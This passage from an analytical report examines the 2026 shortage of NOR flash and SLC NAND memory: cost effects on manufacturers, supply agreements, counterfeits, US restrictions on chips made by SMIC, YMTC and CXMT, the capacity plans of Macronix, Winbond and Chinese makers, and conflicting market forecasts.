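Medical and military manufacturers are in a similar position. Their products often stay unchanged for five to ten years, and a new memory chip can trigger revalidation or a regulatory review that costs far more than any saving on the chip, according to Iuorio's *Memory is Breaking Product Plans*. Iuorio, who works for Avnet, a large distributor of electronic parts, says a manufacturer can wait, pay or redesign.

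### What a quadrupled price adds

For most products, paying is much cheaper than redesigning. This table is illustrative, and all its starting costs are assumptions. The fourfold rise is close to what TrendForce's estimate and forecast would together imply for high-density NOR over 2026, but it overstates the rise for the small chip in the smart plug.

| Product | Cost of all parts | NOR chip before | NOR chip after | Rise in cost of parts |
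|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart plug | $5 | $0.15 | $0.60 | 9% |
| Home router | $30 | $0.50 | $2.00 | 5% |
| Factory controller | $300 | $1.00 | $4.00 | 1% |

Suppose the router's maker earns $10 on each router. On a batch of 10,000, the higher NOR price costs it $15,000. If the NOR chips don't arrive, it loses or postpones $100,000 of profit and has $295,000 worth of other parts in storage. It would be better off building the router at any NOR price up to $10.50, which is 21 times the old price.

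DRAM and NAND have raised router makers' costs more. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that memory rose from about 3% of the cost of parts in low- and mid-range routers to more than 20% in the year to February 2026. For the $30 router, that raises the cost of memory from $0.90 to about $7.30 and the total cost of parts by 21%. Part of the increase may come from SLC NAND, since many routers use it, but Counterpoint doesn't separate it from other NAND.

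A price rise alone can stop production if the margin is thin enough. Iuorio gives the example of a small board with $20 of parts, including $5 of RAM. If the RAM goes to $20, the parts cost $35, and the manufacturer may decide the product is no longer worth making. The smart plug's maker could reach that point because of NOR prices, but the factory controller's maker almost certainly won't.

Muschter (2026) writes in *The Memory Supercycle* that even paying a premium for industrial flash no longer guarantees delivery without long-term planning. Makers that ration chips favour existing customers, and a chip takes months to make, so all the chips due this quarter may already be sold when a late bidder makes an offer.

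### Delays and price rises so far

Very little of the documented harm can be traced to NOR flash or SLC NAND. In the survey that Evertiq reports, 24% of the engineers had delayed product launches because of the memory shortage and 11% had discontinued products, but the survey covered memory as a whole. Memphis Electronic, which ran the survey with a partner, sells memory, and companies that had struggled to buy it may have been more likely to respond.

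El_Chez's search is one of the few cases that clearly concern NOR, but El_Chez is one developer buying from distributors, as small customers do. A large manufacturer with a contract might still have been receiving the same chips. Lee reports that delivery of the 512 Mb Winbond chip took more than 52 weeks by April. If Winbond takes about as long to make a chip as Macronix does, half of that wait was time in a queue, which double orders may have lengthened. A seller of the alternative also has an interest in making the wait sound long.

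For SLC NAND, *How AI Broke the Memory Market* (Fleischer, 2026) describes longer lead times and larger minimum orders for embedded designs, but doesn't name a product that they delayed. Muschter says that makers of data-centre infrastructure can't build some modules or ship some systems because they lack minor flash parts. If this is true, AI companies are delaying their own data centres by buying up the memory. But Muschter doesn't identify any of these systems, and works for Swissbit, which sells industrial flash storage.

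Most named companies blame something other than NOR flash or SLC NAND, or don't specify. SolidRun, which makes small computers for industry, told customers that lead times for some parts had grown from a few weeks to more than thirty. According to the notice, reproduced in CNX Software's *Electronic components price and lead time increases announced across the board* (2026), the shortage began with DDR4 (an older type of DRAM) and NAND, then spread to processors and other parts. The same article reports that Sonoff raised the list price of a smart-home hub with 2 gigabytes of DRAM by $20 and that of a 4-gigabyte version by $30, citing material costs.

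Raspberry Pi's prices point even more clearly to DRAM. According to a comment at CNX Software that quotes the company's announcement, the price of its 1-gigabyte boards did not change early in the year, while 2-gigabyte boards went up by $10 and 16-gigabyte boards by $60. These boards all boot from a small NOR chip, whatever their DRAM capacity, so if NOR had been a large part of the problem, the 1-gigabyte boards would have gone up too. These price changes came before most of the 2026 rise in NOR prices, but such a small chip would still cost little after that rise.

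VoCore's *DDR2 Price is Crazy* likewise attributes the price rise for its tiny computers to an old type of DRAM. Tom's Hardware's *AI boom forces delays on Transcend SSDs, SD cards and flash drives* reports late deliveries caused by mainstream NAND. Some chip shortages in the car industry don't involve memory. Claims Journal's *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) reports that Nexperia, which makes simple parts such as diodes and transistors, was "totally oversubscribed" in November.

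The lack of cases is only moderately good evidence that production has continued. Manufacturers seldom announce which 50-cent part held up a shipment, and a general complaint about "memory" could include NOR. Carmakers would be the exception, because a stopped assembly line is hard to hide and they openly blamed chips in 2021. So far, the most likely outcome is higher costs for most companies and missed deliveries for some small ones.

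### Long-term agreements and stockpiles

Large buyers have tried to secure supply in advance. General Motors signed a long-term agreement with Micron in July that covers NOR, low-power DRAM and UFS, a faster successor to eMMC, according to Micron (2026). SLC NAND is not on the list. Ford signed its own long-term deal with Micron within days, according to Mishra (2026). Micron (2026) then announced agreements with seven companies that supply the car industry, including Denso and Hyundai Mobis, and said they would make supply and pricing more certain. GM obtained its commitment on NOR while other buyers were placing final orders for the NOR parts that Micron is discontinuing.

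These agreements suit companies that can predict their needs and bear the losses if they are wrong. Suppliers increasingly want orders that the buyer can't cancel or return, Iuorio writes, and sometimes set the price only when they ship. A carmaker can accept those terms more easily than a firm that builds 5,000 instruments a year. In *AI memory squeeze pushes automakers to shield supply chains*, Huang (2026) found carmakers hedging their supply and absorbing higher memory costs. Large technology companies have other advantages. NetApp, which sells data storage systems, qualifies several components for the same job to get first access to supply, its chief executive told CRN in *NetApp Posts Record All-Flash Revenue Amid Soaring Memory Prices*. Cisco, the networking company, has been revising its contracts with customers and resellers because of the memory shortage, according to Channel Dive.

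TrendForce's *SLC NAND Price Surge* (2026) advises buyers to secure long-term supply instead of minimizing cost. Only 13% of the engineers in Evertiq's report said their companies had signed long-term agreements, while 42% said theirs had increased safety stocks or inventory planning. Just 6% were confident they could forecast their memory needs for the next year, which makes a binding contract risky.

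Holding extra stock of such cheap parts costs little once a company has found them. A company that makes a million routers a year ties up $1 million if it keeps six months' supply of $2 NOR chips. If it borrows at 8%, that costs $80,000 a year, or 8 cents a router. A start-up may not have the cash, and a small buyer on allocation can't build a stock from deliveries that don't cover its production.

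A final order for a discontinued chip is riskier. Suppose a factory-controller maker expects to build 20,000 units a year for five years after the last shipment. It needs 100,000 chips, which at $8 each cost $800,000 up front. If each unused chip wastes $8 and each missing chip loses $100 in profit, the company should keep adding to the order as long as it has more than a 7% chance of needing the next chip (8 ÷ 108). That means buying far more than it expects to use, which leaves fewer chips for other buyers. The company also has to store the chips dry, because moisture absorbed by their packages can crack them during soldering.

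### Counterfeits and Chinese-made chips

Buyers who can't get chips from the maker or an authorized distributor often turn to independent brokers, where the risk of counterfeits is higher. Past shortages brought more counterfeits onto the market, and rising prices create the same incentive to sell them now. There is no reliable count of counterfeit NOR and SLC NAND chips in 2026.

Fakes are usually real chips with false markings. Counterfeiters remove them from scrapped boards, clean them and print new labels, perhaps with a higher capacity or temperature rating. False capacity is fairly easy to detect. If a 64 Mb chip carries a 128 Mb label, data written to the upper half typically overwrites the lower half, so a full write-and-read test exposes it. Wear is harder to detect, because a used chip may pass every test on arrival and lose its data years early. An ordinary chip relabelled for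 cars could work until the first very hot or cold day. Laboratories can X-ray samples or dissolve the package to examine the silicon, but that destroys some of the chips and can cost more than a small batch is worth.

Chinese makers are a legitimate alternative for most buyers, but not for all. From December 2027, Section 5949 of the US National Defense Authorization Act of December 2022 will bar federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips designed or made by the foundry SMIC, the memory makers YMTC and CXMT, or their affiliates. The law doesn't name GigaDevice, XTX, Puya or Giantec, but these companies rely on outside factories, so the ban would cover any of their chips that SMIC makes.

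Companies that sell only to households can ignore this rule, but a company that also sells the same router or medical monitor to a US agency must either know which foundry made each batch of flash or keep a separate version for the government. Chips from GigaDevice's new foundries outside China could help these companies. Some Chinese buyers face the opposite restriction. In May 2023, China's internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products.

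## When new supply will arrive

A manufacturer that can't switch chips or outbid other buyers has to wait until chipmakers produce more or other customers order less. Forecasts of when that will happen range from the second half of 2027 to 2028 or later, but most are about mainstream NAND or DRAM. Chipmakers' building plans are a better guide, and they include little new NOR capacity. Macronix's expansion will mostly make NAND and eMMC, and Winbond's new Kaohsiung building will make DRAM.

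### Announced capacity from 2026 to 2030

Macronix is investing NT$37.8 billion (about $1.2 billion) in two stages. According to 黃, Wu told investors in October that the first stage, worth NT$22 billion, should reach mass production in the second half of 2027. The other NT$15.8 billion may not add output until 2028, because the equipment takes longer to arrive. In September 理財周刊 expected most of the new capacity to come into use during 2027, so part of the plan may already have been delayed.

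Macronix's expansion will add 4,000 to 5,000 wafers a month, with priority given to NAND and eMMC. It will help SLC NAND buyers only if Macronix uses some of the new capacity for SLC. In September, more than 70% of the company's NAND capacity was making MLC. If Macronix divides the new wafers the same way, at most 1,500 a month will be SLC.

Winbond's board approved about NT$73 billion ($2.3 billion) in November, mainly for Module B, a second building at its Kaohsiung plant. The money covers construction, mechanical and electrical work, and memory equipment with long delivery times. According to 廖, work starts on 29 December 2026, small shipments follow in the second half of 2029, and the building reaches full output in 2030. Taipei Times reported in August that the building will start with 10,000 wafers a month and have room for 50,000.

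None of the products announced for Module B is flash. 龙's *存储产能洽谈已排至2030年！华邦电子提前启动扩产计划* lists standard DRAM, two kinds of DRAM designed for stacking with other chips, and silicon capacitors, which steady the power supply of AI processors. The building could still help flash buyers indirectly, because Winbond makes its flash in Taichung and any DRAM production it moved from there to Kaohsiung would free space. But the reported plans don't include such a move.

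According to Borecraft's blog post *Winbond’s specialty memory lines are sold out into 2027*, Winbond has budgeted NT$42.1 billion for 2026, which should raise its DRAM capacity by about 60% and its flash capacity by about 20%. At Winbond's 2024 market shares, 20% more flash would add about 5.5% to the world's NOR supply and 2.2% to its SLC NAND supply. Blocks and Files reported a larger increase in February, of 30–40% in NOR capacity. Both reports could be right if Winbond is expanding NOR faster than SLC NAND, or if one figure measures wafers and the other bits.

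Winbond's purchase of Infineon's NOR business won't add capacity. The deal should close in the second half of 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *華邦電11.2億美元收購英飛凌記憶體 Spansion復活、2H27完成交易* (2026).

The timeline also includes the final shipments of discontinued chips, since new supply has to replace those before it can ease the shortage.

| Date | Company | Change | Chips affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| During 2026 | Winbond | About 20% more flash capacity | NOR and SLC NAND |
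| Second half of 2026 | GigaDevice | Output recovers after its change of foundries | NOR |
| 2027 | Ingenic | "Marked" growth in capacity | NOR |
| September 2027 | Micron | Last shipments of selected parts | NOR, SLC NAND and old DRAM |
| Second half of 2027 | Macronix | Output from the NT$22 billion stage | Mainly NAND and eMMC |
| Late 2027 to late 2028 | Macronix | Possible launch of larger 3D NOR chips | NOR |
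| 2028 | Macronix | Possible output from the NT$15.8 billion stage | Mainly NAND and eMMC |
| End of 2028 | Kioxia | Last shipments of discontinued 2D NAND | SLC, MLC and TLC NAND |
| Second half of 2029 | Winbond | First small shipments from Module B | DRAM |
| 2030 | Winbond | Full output from Module B | DRAM |

For SLC NAND, suppliers leaving the market could remove more capacity than expansions add. Kioxia sold $813 million of it in 2024. If a 4 Gb chip cost about a dollar then, a wafer of 3,400 chips brought in about $3,400, and Kioxia was using about 20,000 wafers a month. Even if Macronix used its whole expansion for SLC, it would replace at most a quarter of that. The gap will be smaller if Kioxia keeps its newer SLC process, but Kioxia has not said in its notices whether it will.

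### Chinese makers

Chinese companies are the most likely source of additional NOR in 2027. Most are fabless, so they expand by buying more wafers from foundries, mainly SMIC and Hua Hong in Shanghai and XMC in Wuhan. That can be much quicker than building a plant, but it can be expensive. 中财网's *兆易创新DRAM产能扩张 产品迭代驱动业绩爆发* (2026) reports that GigaDevice expects to spend 5.7 billion yuan (around $800 million) on outsourced DRAM production in 2026, largely because foundries have raised their prices.

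The most optimistic company is Ingenic, a Beijing chip designer that owns the memory supplier ISSI. It told analysts in October that it had largely solved its NOR capacity problem and had begun selling to a leading supplier of AI servers, according to 第一财经's *君正股份：DRAM产能仍受限，新增产能预计2027年后才能陆续到位* (2026). Its DRAM was still short of capacity, but a week later it predicted that its NOR capacity would grow markedly in 2027, according to 东方财富网's *君正股份：预计2027年DRAM仍处于供给偏紧状态，NOR Flash明年产能将有明显增长* (2026).

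Ingenic gave no volume figures and isn't among the three largest NOR makers, so even marked growth may add little to world supply. Still, it apparently found enough wafers while Macronix was cutting NOR output to make NAND. That suggests some factories can make more NOR, and that part of the shortage comes from what their owners choose to make.

GigaDevice already offers high-density NOR chips, but TrendForce still expects Chinese output to slow price rises mainly for consumer chips of 128 Mb and below, 蘇 reports. Buyers' requirements are therefore a bigger obstacle than chip density. A maker of toys or earbuds can approve a new chip in weeks, while a carmaker may take more than a year. From December 2027, as more SMIC-made chips become available, customers who sell to US federal agencies will also have to avoid them.

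GigaDevice has new 4 and 8 Gb SLC NAND chips for cars and industrial equipment, the sizes that former MLC buyers want. It had only 2.2% of the SLC NAND market in 2024, so tripling its output would add about 4% to world supply.

Extra supply of low-density chips could still help buyers of higher-density ones. If Chinese competition makes 64 and 128 Mb chips less profitable, Winbond can use more of its wafers for 256 Mb and above. Macronix is already focusing on customers that are harder for new suppliers to win. Asked about Chinese expansion, Wu said the company would not compete with large makers on capacity and would focus on medical equipment, data centres and space communications.

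### Why record margins don't bring chips quickly

In June, TrendForce saw no significant expansion plans. By September, it was reporting that Taiwanese and Chinese NOR suppliers had raised their investment, but it still expected a shortage of medium- and high-density chips in the short term. New capacity has to go through several slow steps before it produces chips that customers can use.

If a machine for an existing Macronix plant arrived in March 2027, engineers would spend three months installing it and running trials, then start making wafers for sale in June. A chip takes five or six months to make, so customers would receive the first ones in November or December. The early wafers may also contain many faulty chips, as happened with Macronix's eMMC.

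Customers then have to approve the chips. Approval is fairly quick if the maker has only added more machines of a kind it already uses. A chip made on a new process needs far more testing, which could take 13 to 33 months for a car if the stages run one after another. A new chip that reached carmakers in December 2027 might therefore go into cars between early 2029 and autumn 2030.

A maker without spare factory space has to construct a building first. Winbond can begin installing equipment in Module B in early 2029 at the earliest, about two years after construction starts.

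Chipmakers also have reason to doubt that high prices will last long enough to cover the cost of new capacity. Macronix's expansion costs about NT$8.4 million for each extra wafer of monthly capacity. At third-quarter prices, a wafer brought in about NT$300,000, of which some NT$210,000 was gross profit, so the investment would pay for itself in a little over three years. Gross profit a year earlier was about a fifteenth as large, and at that rate the payback would take around 50 years. Idle lines made the 2025 figure unusually low, so a full factory would do better even at low prices. Macronix still needs prices to stay high until about the end of 2030 to recover its money within the shorter period.

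The Kaohsiung plant that Winbond is now extending opened at the wrong time. Winbond announced the NT$335 billion factory in September 2017, during the previous NOR shortage. Taipei Times reported that the company had not invested in a new factory since 2004, as the market swung repeatedly between shortage and oversupply. Production began in late 2022, when memory prices were collapsing.

This time Winbond is trying to share the risk with its customers. It will install equipment in stages, based on their forecasts and long-term agreements, instead of filling the whole building at once. *Winbond sees tighter memory supply and bigger expansion payoff ahead* (Han, 2026) reports that customers are seeking supply for 2029 and 2030. Firm orders that far ahead make it safer to buy machines, but they don't help a router maker that needs chips next month.

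Some memory makers are warning against overconfidence. GigaDevice told investors in June, after a sharp rise in its shares, that memory has always been cyclical and that supply and demand would eventually rebalance. Winbond's chairman, Arthur Chiao, said in November that memory prices and profits had risen far enough. He warned that consumers and the economy suffer if memory makers do well while other companies are in trouble (Chen, 2026, *Winbond chairman urges restraint in memory rally*). A week earlier, however, Winbond's president had told investors that he saw room for further price rises.

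### More bits from the same wafers

Makers can raise output sooner by fitting more memory onto each wafer. Winbond's 45-nanometre NOR process gives up to 66% more bits per wafer than its 58-nanometre one. If half of Winbond's NOR wafers already use the newer process, switching the rest would raise its NOR output by another 25% and world supply by nearly 7%. At the industry's average density, that equals about 5,000 extra wafers a month, roughly the size of Macronix's entire expansion. The share of Winbond's wafers still on the older process isn't public, but TrendForce describes the newer one as fully ramped, which suggests that much of the gain may already be in the 2026 figures.

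GigaDevice could similarly get up to 49% more bits per wafer by moving from 55 to 45 nanometres. In practice the gain is smaller, especially for low-density chips, because the circuits that produce the high programming voltages and the pads that connect the chip to its package shrink less than the memory cells.

A shrink reduces output while engineers adjust the line, and customers have to approve what is physically a new chip, even if it has the same capacity and pin layout. A carmaker may insist on the old version for years, so the chipmaker has to keep some wafers on the older process. Each shrink gives only a one-time gain in output, and few shrinks may remain, because NOR cells are already close to the length at which current leaks through them during programming.

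Stacking cells avoids that limit. Macronix engineers have published a 3D design in which a pillar runs through many layers and contains two vertical conductors, a source line and a drain line. The cell in each layer bridges the two, which connects the cells in parallel, as NOR requires. Because all the layers share the same two conductors, no layer needs its own contacts.

Wu said in October that a new version of Macronix's 3D NOR had fixed some of its earlier technical problems and that higher-density chips might be ready in one to two years. Macronix is still working on the quality of the high-density version. Data-centre customers will probably get it first, because they want the highest-density chips and can approve them faster than carmakers. If they switched to 3D NOR, Macronix could sell more of its ordinary chips to other customers, but that is unlikely to ease the shortage much before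 2028. 3D NOR is already late because Macronix put its NAND expansion first.

### Forecasts and what they cover

Published forecasts seem to contradict one another, but many of them concern different kinds of memory.

| Forecaster | Date (2026) | Memory | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Motion | June | NAND in general | Shortage may worsen in 2027 |
| TrendForce | July | Mainstream NAND | Shortage eases in the second half of 2027 |
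| GigaDevice | September | SLC NAND | Upturn lasts through at least the end of 2027 |
| Winbond | November | Memory in general | Supply may be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, and tight until 2028 |
| TrendForce | November | Mainstream NAND | Prices fall from the first quarter of 2027 |

Silicon Motion, which makes controller chips for solid-state drives, disagrees with TrendForce. It said in June that the shortage would not ease much in 2026 and could get worse in 2027, according to TechNews 科技新報's *AI 吃掉八成 NAND 產能，慧榮：供應缺口 2027 年恐更嚴峻* (2026). According to the headline, AI is consuming 80% of NAND capacity. That is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's figures in TechSpot's *NAND shortages could finally ease in 2027* (2026), where servers of all kinds use a little over 40% of NAND and phones and notebooks use nearly another 40%.

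TrendForce put the shortfall in 2026 at only 4–5% of supply. It expected newer processes and new equipment in China to close the gap, while phone production fell by 15–20% and notebook shipments by about 10%. NAND prices began to fall in November, which so far supports TrendForce's forecast over Silicon Motion's, although prices turned well before TrendForce expected.

Winbond's forecast is based mainly on DRAM. According to 黃, the company's president argued that large makers will devote more capacity to advanced products, leaving less for older types such as conventional DRAM, and that new capacity can't open quickly. He was positive about SLC NAND in 2027 and high-density NOR prices, but he gave no separate date for the end of either shortage. Other makers' longer forecasts are also mostly about DRAM or memory as a whole. SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to peak in 2027 and last through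 2030, and the chairman of Adata, which sells memory modules, expects DRAM to stay scarce for ten years.

GigaDevice's forecast is the only one in the table specifically about SLC NAND. Its general manager, He Wei, told investors that the upturn would last until at least the end of 2027, according to 每经网's *兆易创新：2027年DRAM供应紧张局面不会明显缓解* (2026). GigaDevice benefits if people believe this, but the forecast is consistent with when competitors are leaving and when Macronix's new capacity arrives. For NOR, TrendForce's published price forecast runs only to the end of 2026.

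### Why cheaper mainstream NAND may not help

If mainstream NAND becomes plentiful, its makers will have spare machines designed for chips with hundreds of layers. They can't use those machines to make flat 45-nanometre NOR or 24-nanometre SLC NAND without refitting the line, and Samsung has already removed the equipment that could make these chips. A company that has just lost money on NAND is also unlikely to spend more on reviving an old product.

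Cheaper eMMC could still bring some relief, as manufacturers redesign products around it and Macronix moves wafers from MLC back to NOR. But the redesigns take 6 to 12 months, and producing the new NOR chips takes another five or six months. If mainstream prices fall steadily from January 2027, the extra NOR would arrive between about December 2027 and mid-2028.

A fall in NAND prices caused by higher 3D NAND output would not directly help NOR buyers, while one caused by cloud companies building fewer servers would coincide with a fall in orders for high-density NOR. TrendForce cites both causes for the drop expected in 2027, predicting higher output and reporting that Chinese cloud companies have cut their orders.

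### Events that would show who is right

Macronix's new capacity won't yet be producing chips in the first half of 2027, so a sharp fall in both NOR and SLC NAND prices in that period would suggest that customers were using up stockpiles or cutting orders. Extra chips from Winbond's shrinks or from Ingenic could explain a small decline in NOR prices, but not a sharp fall in both.

Prices in the fourth quarter of 2026 will give an earlier, partial indication of whether the shortage is easing. 龙 cites analysts who expected price rises for Winbond's products to slow to 2–5% that quarter, after rises of about 30% for NOR and 50% for SLC NAND in the third. They attributed the third-quarter rise in NOR prices partly to large cloud companies building up stocks. TrendForce's September forecast can be right only if high-density NOR prices rise much faster than 2–5%. If the 2–5% forecast proves right,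 the shortage was easing a year before the main new capacity was due.

| Event | When to look | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| NOR and SLC NAND prices both fall sharply | Before mid-2027 | Stockpiling had inflated demand, or AI spending has weakened |
| Prices fall for small NOR chips but not large ones | During 2027 | Chinese output is reaching consumer products but not cars and servers |
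| Mainstream NAND keeps getting cheaper while SLC NAND does not | By the end of 2027 | The loss of 2D NAND capacity is keeping SLC scarce |
| Macronix moves wafers back from eMMC to NOR | From late 2027 | The MLC shortage has eased enough to make NOR the better business |
| SLC NAND prices rise again as last shipments end | From 2029 | Other makers have not replaced Kioxia's output |
| Winbond delays equipment for Module B | Early 2029 | Customers no longer want the DRAM they discussed in 2026 |
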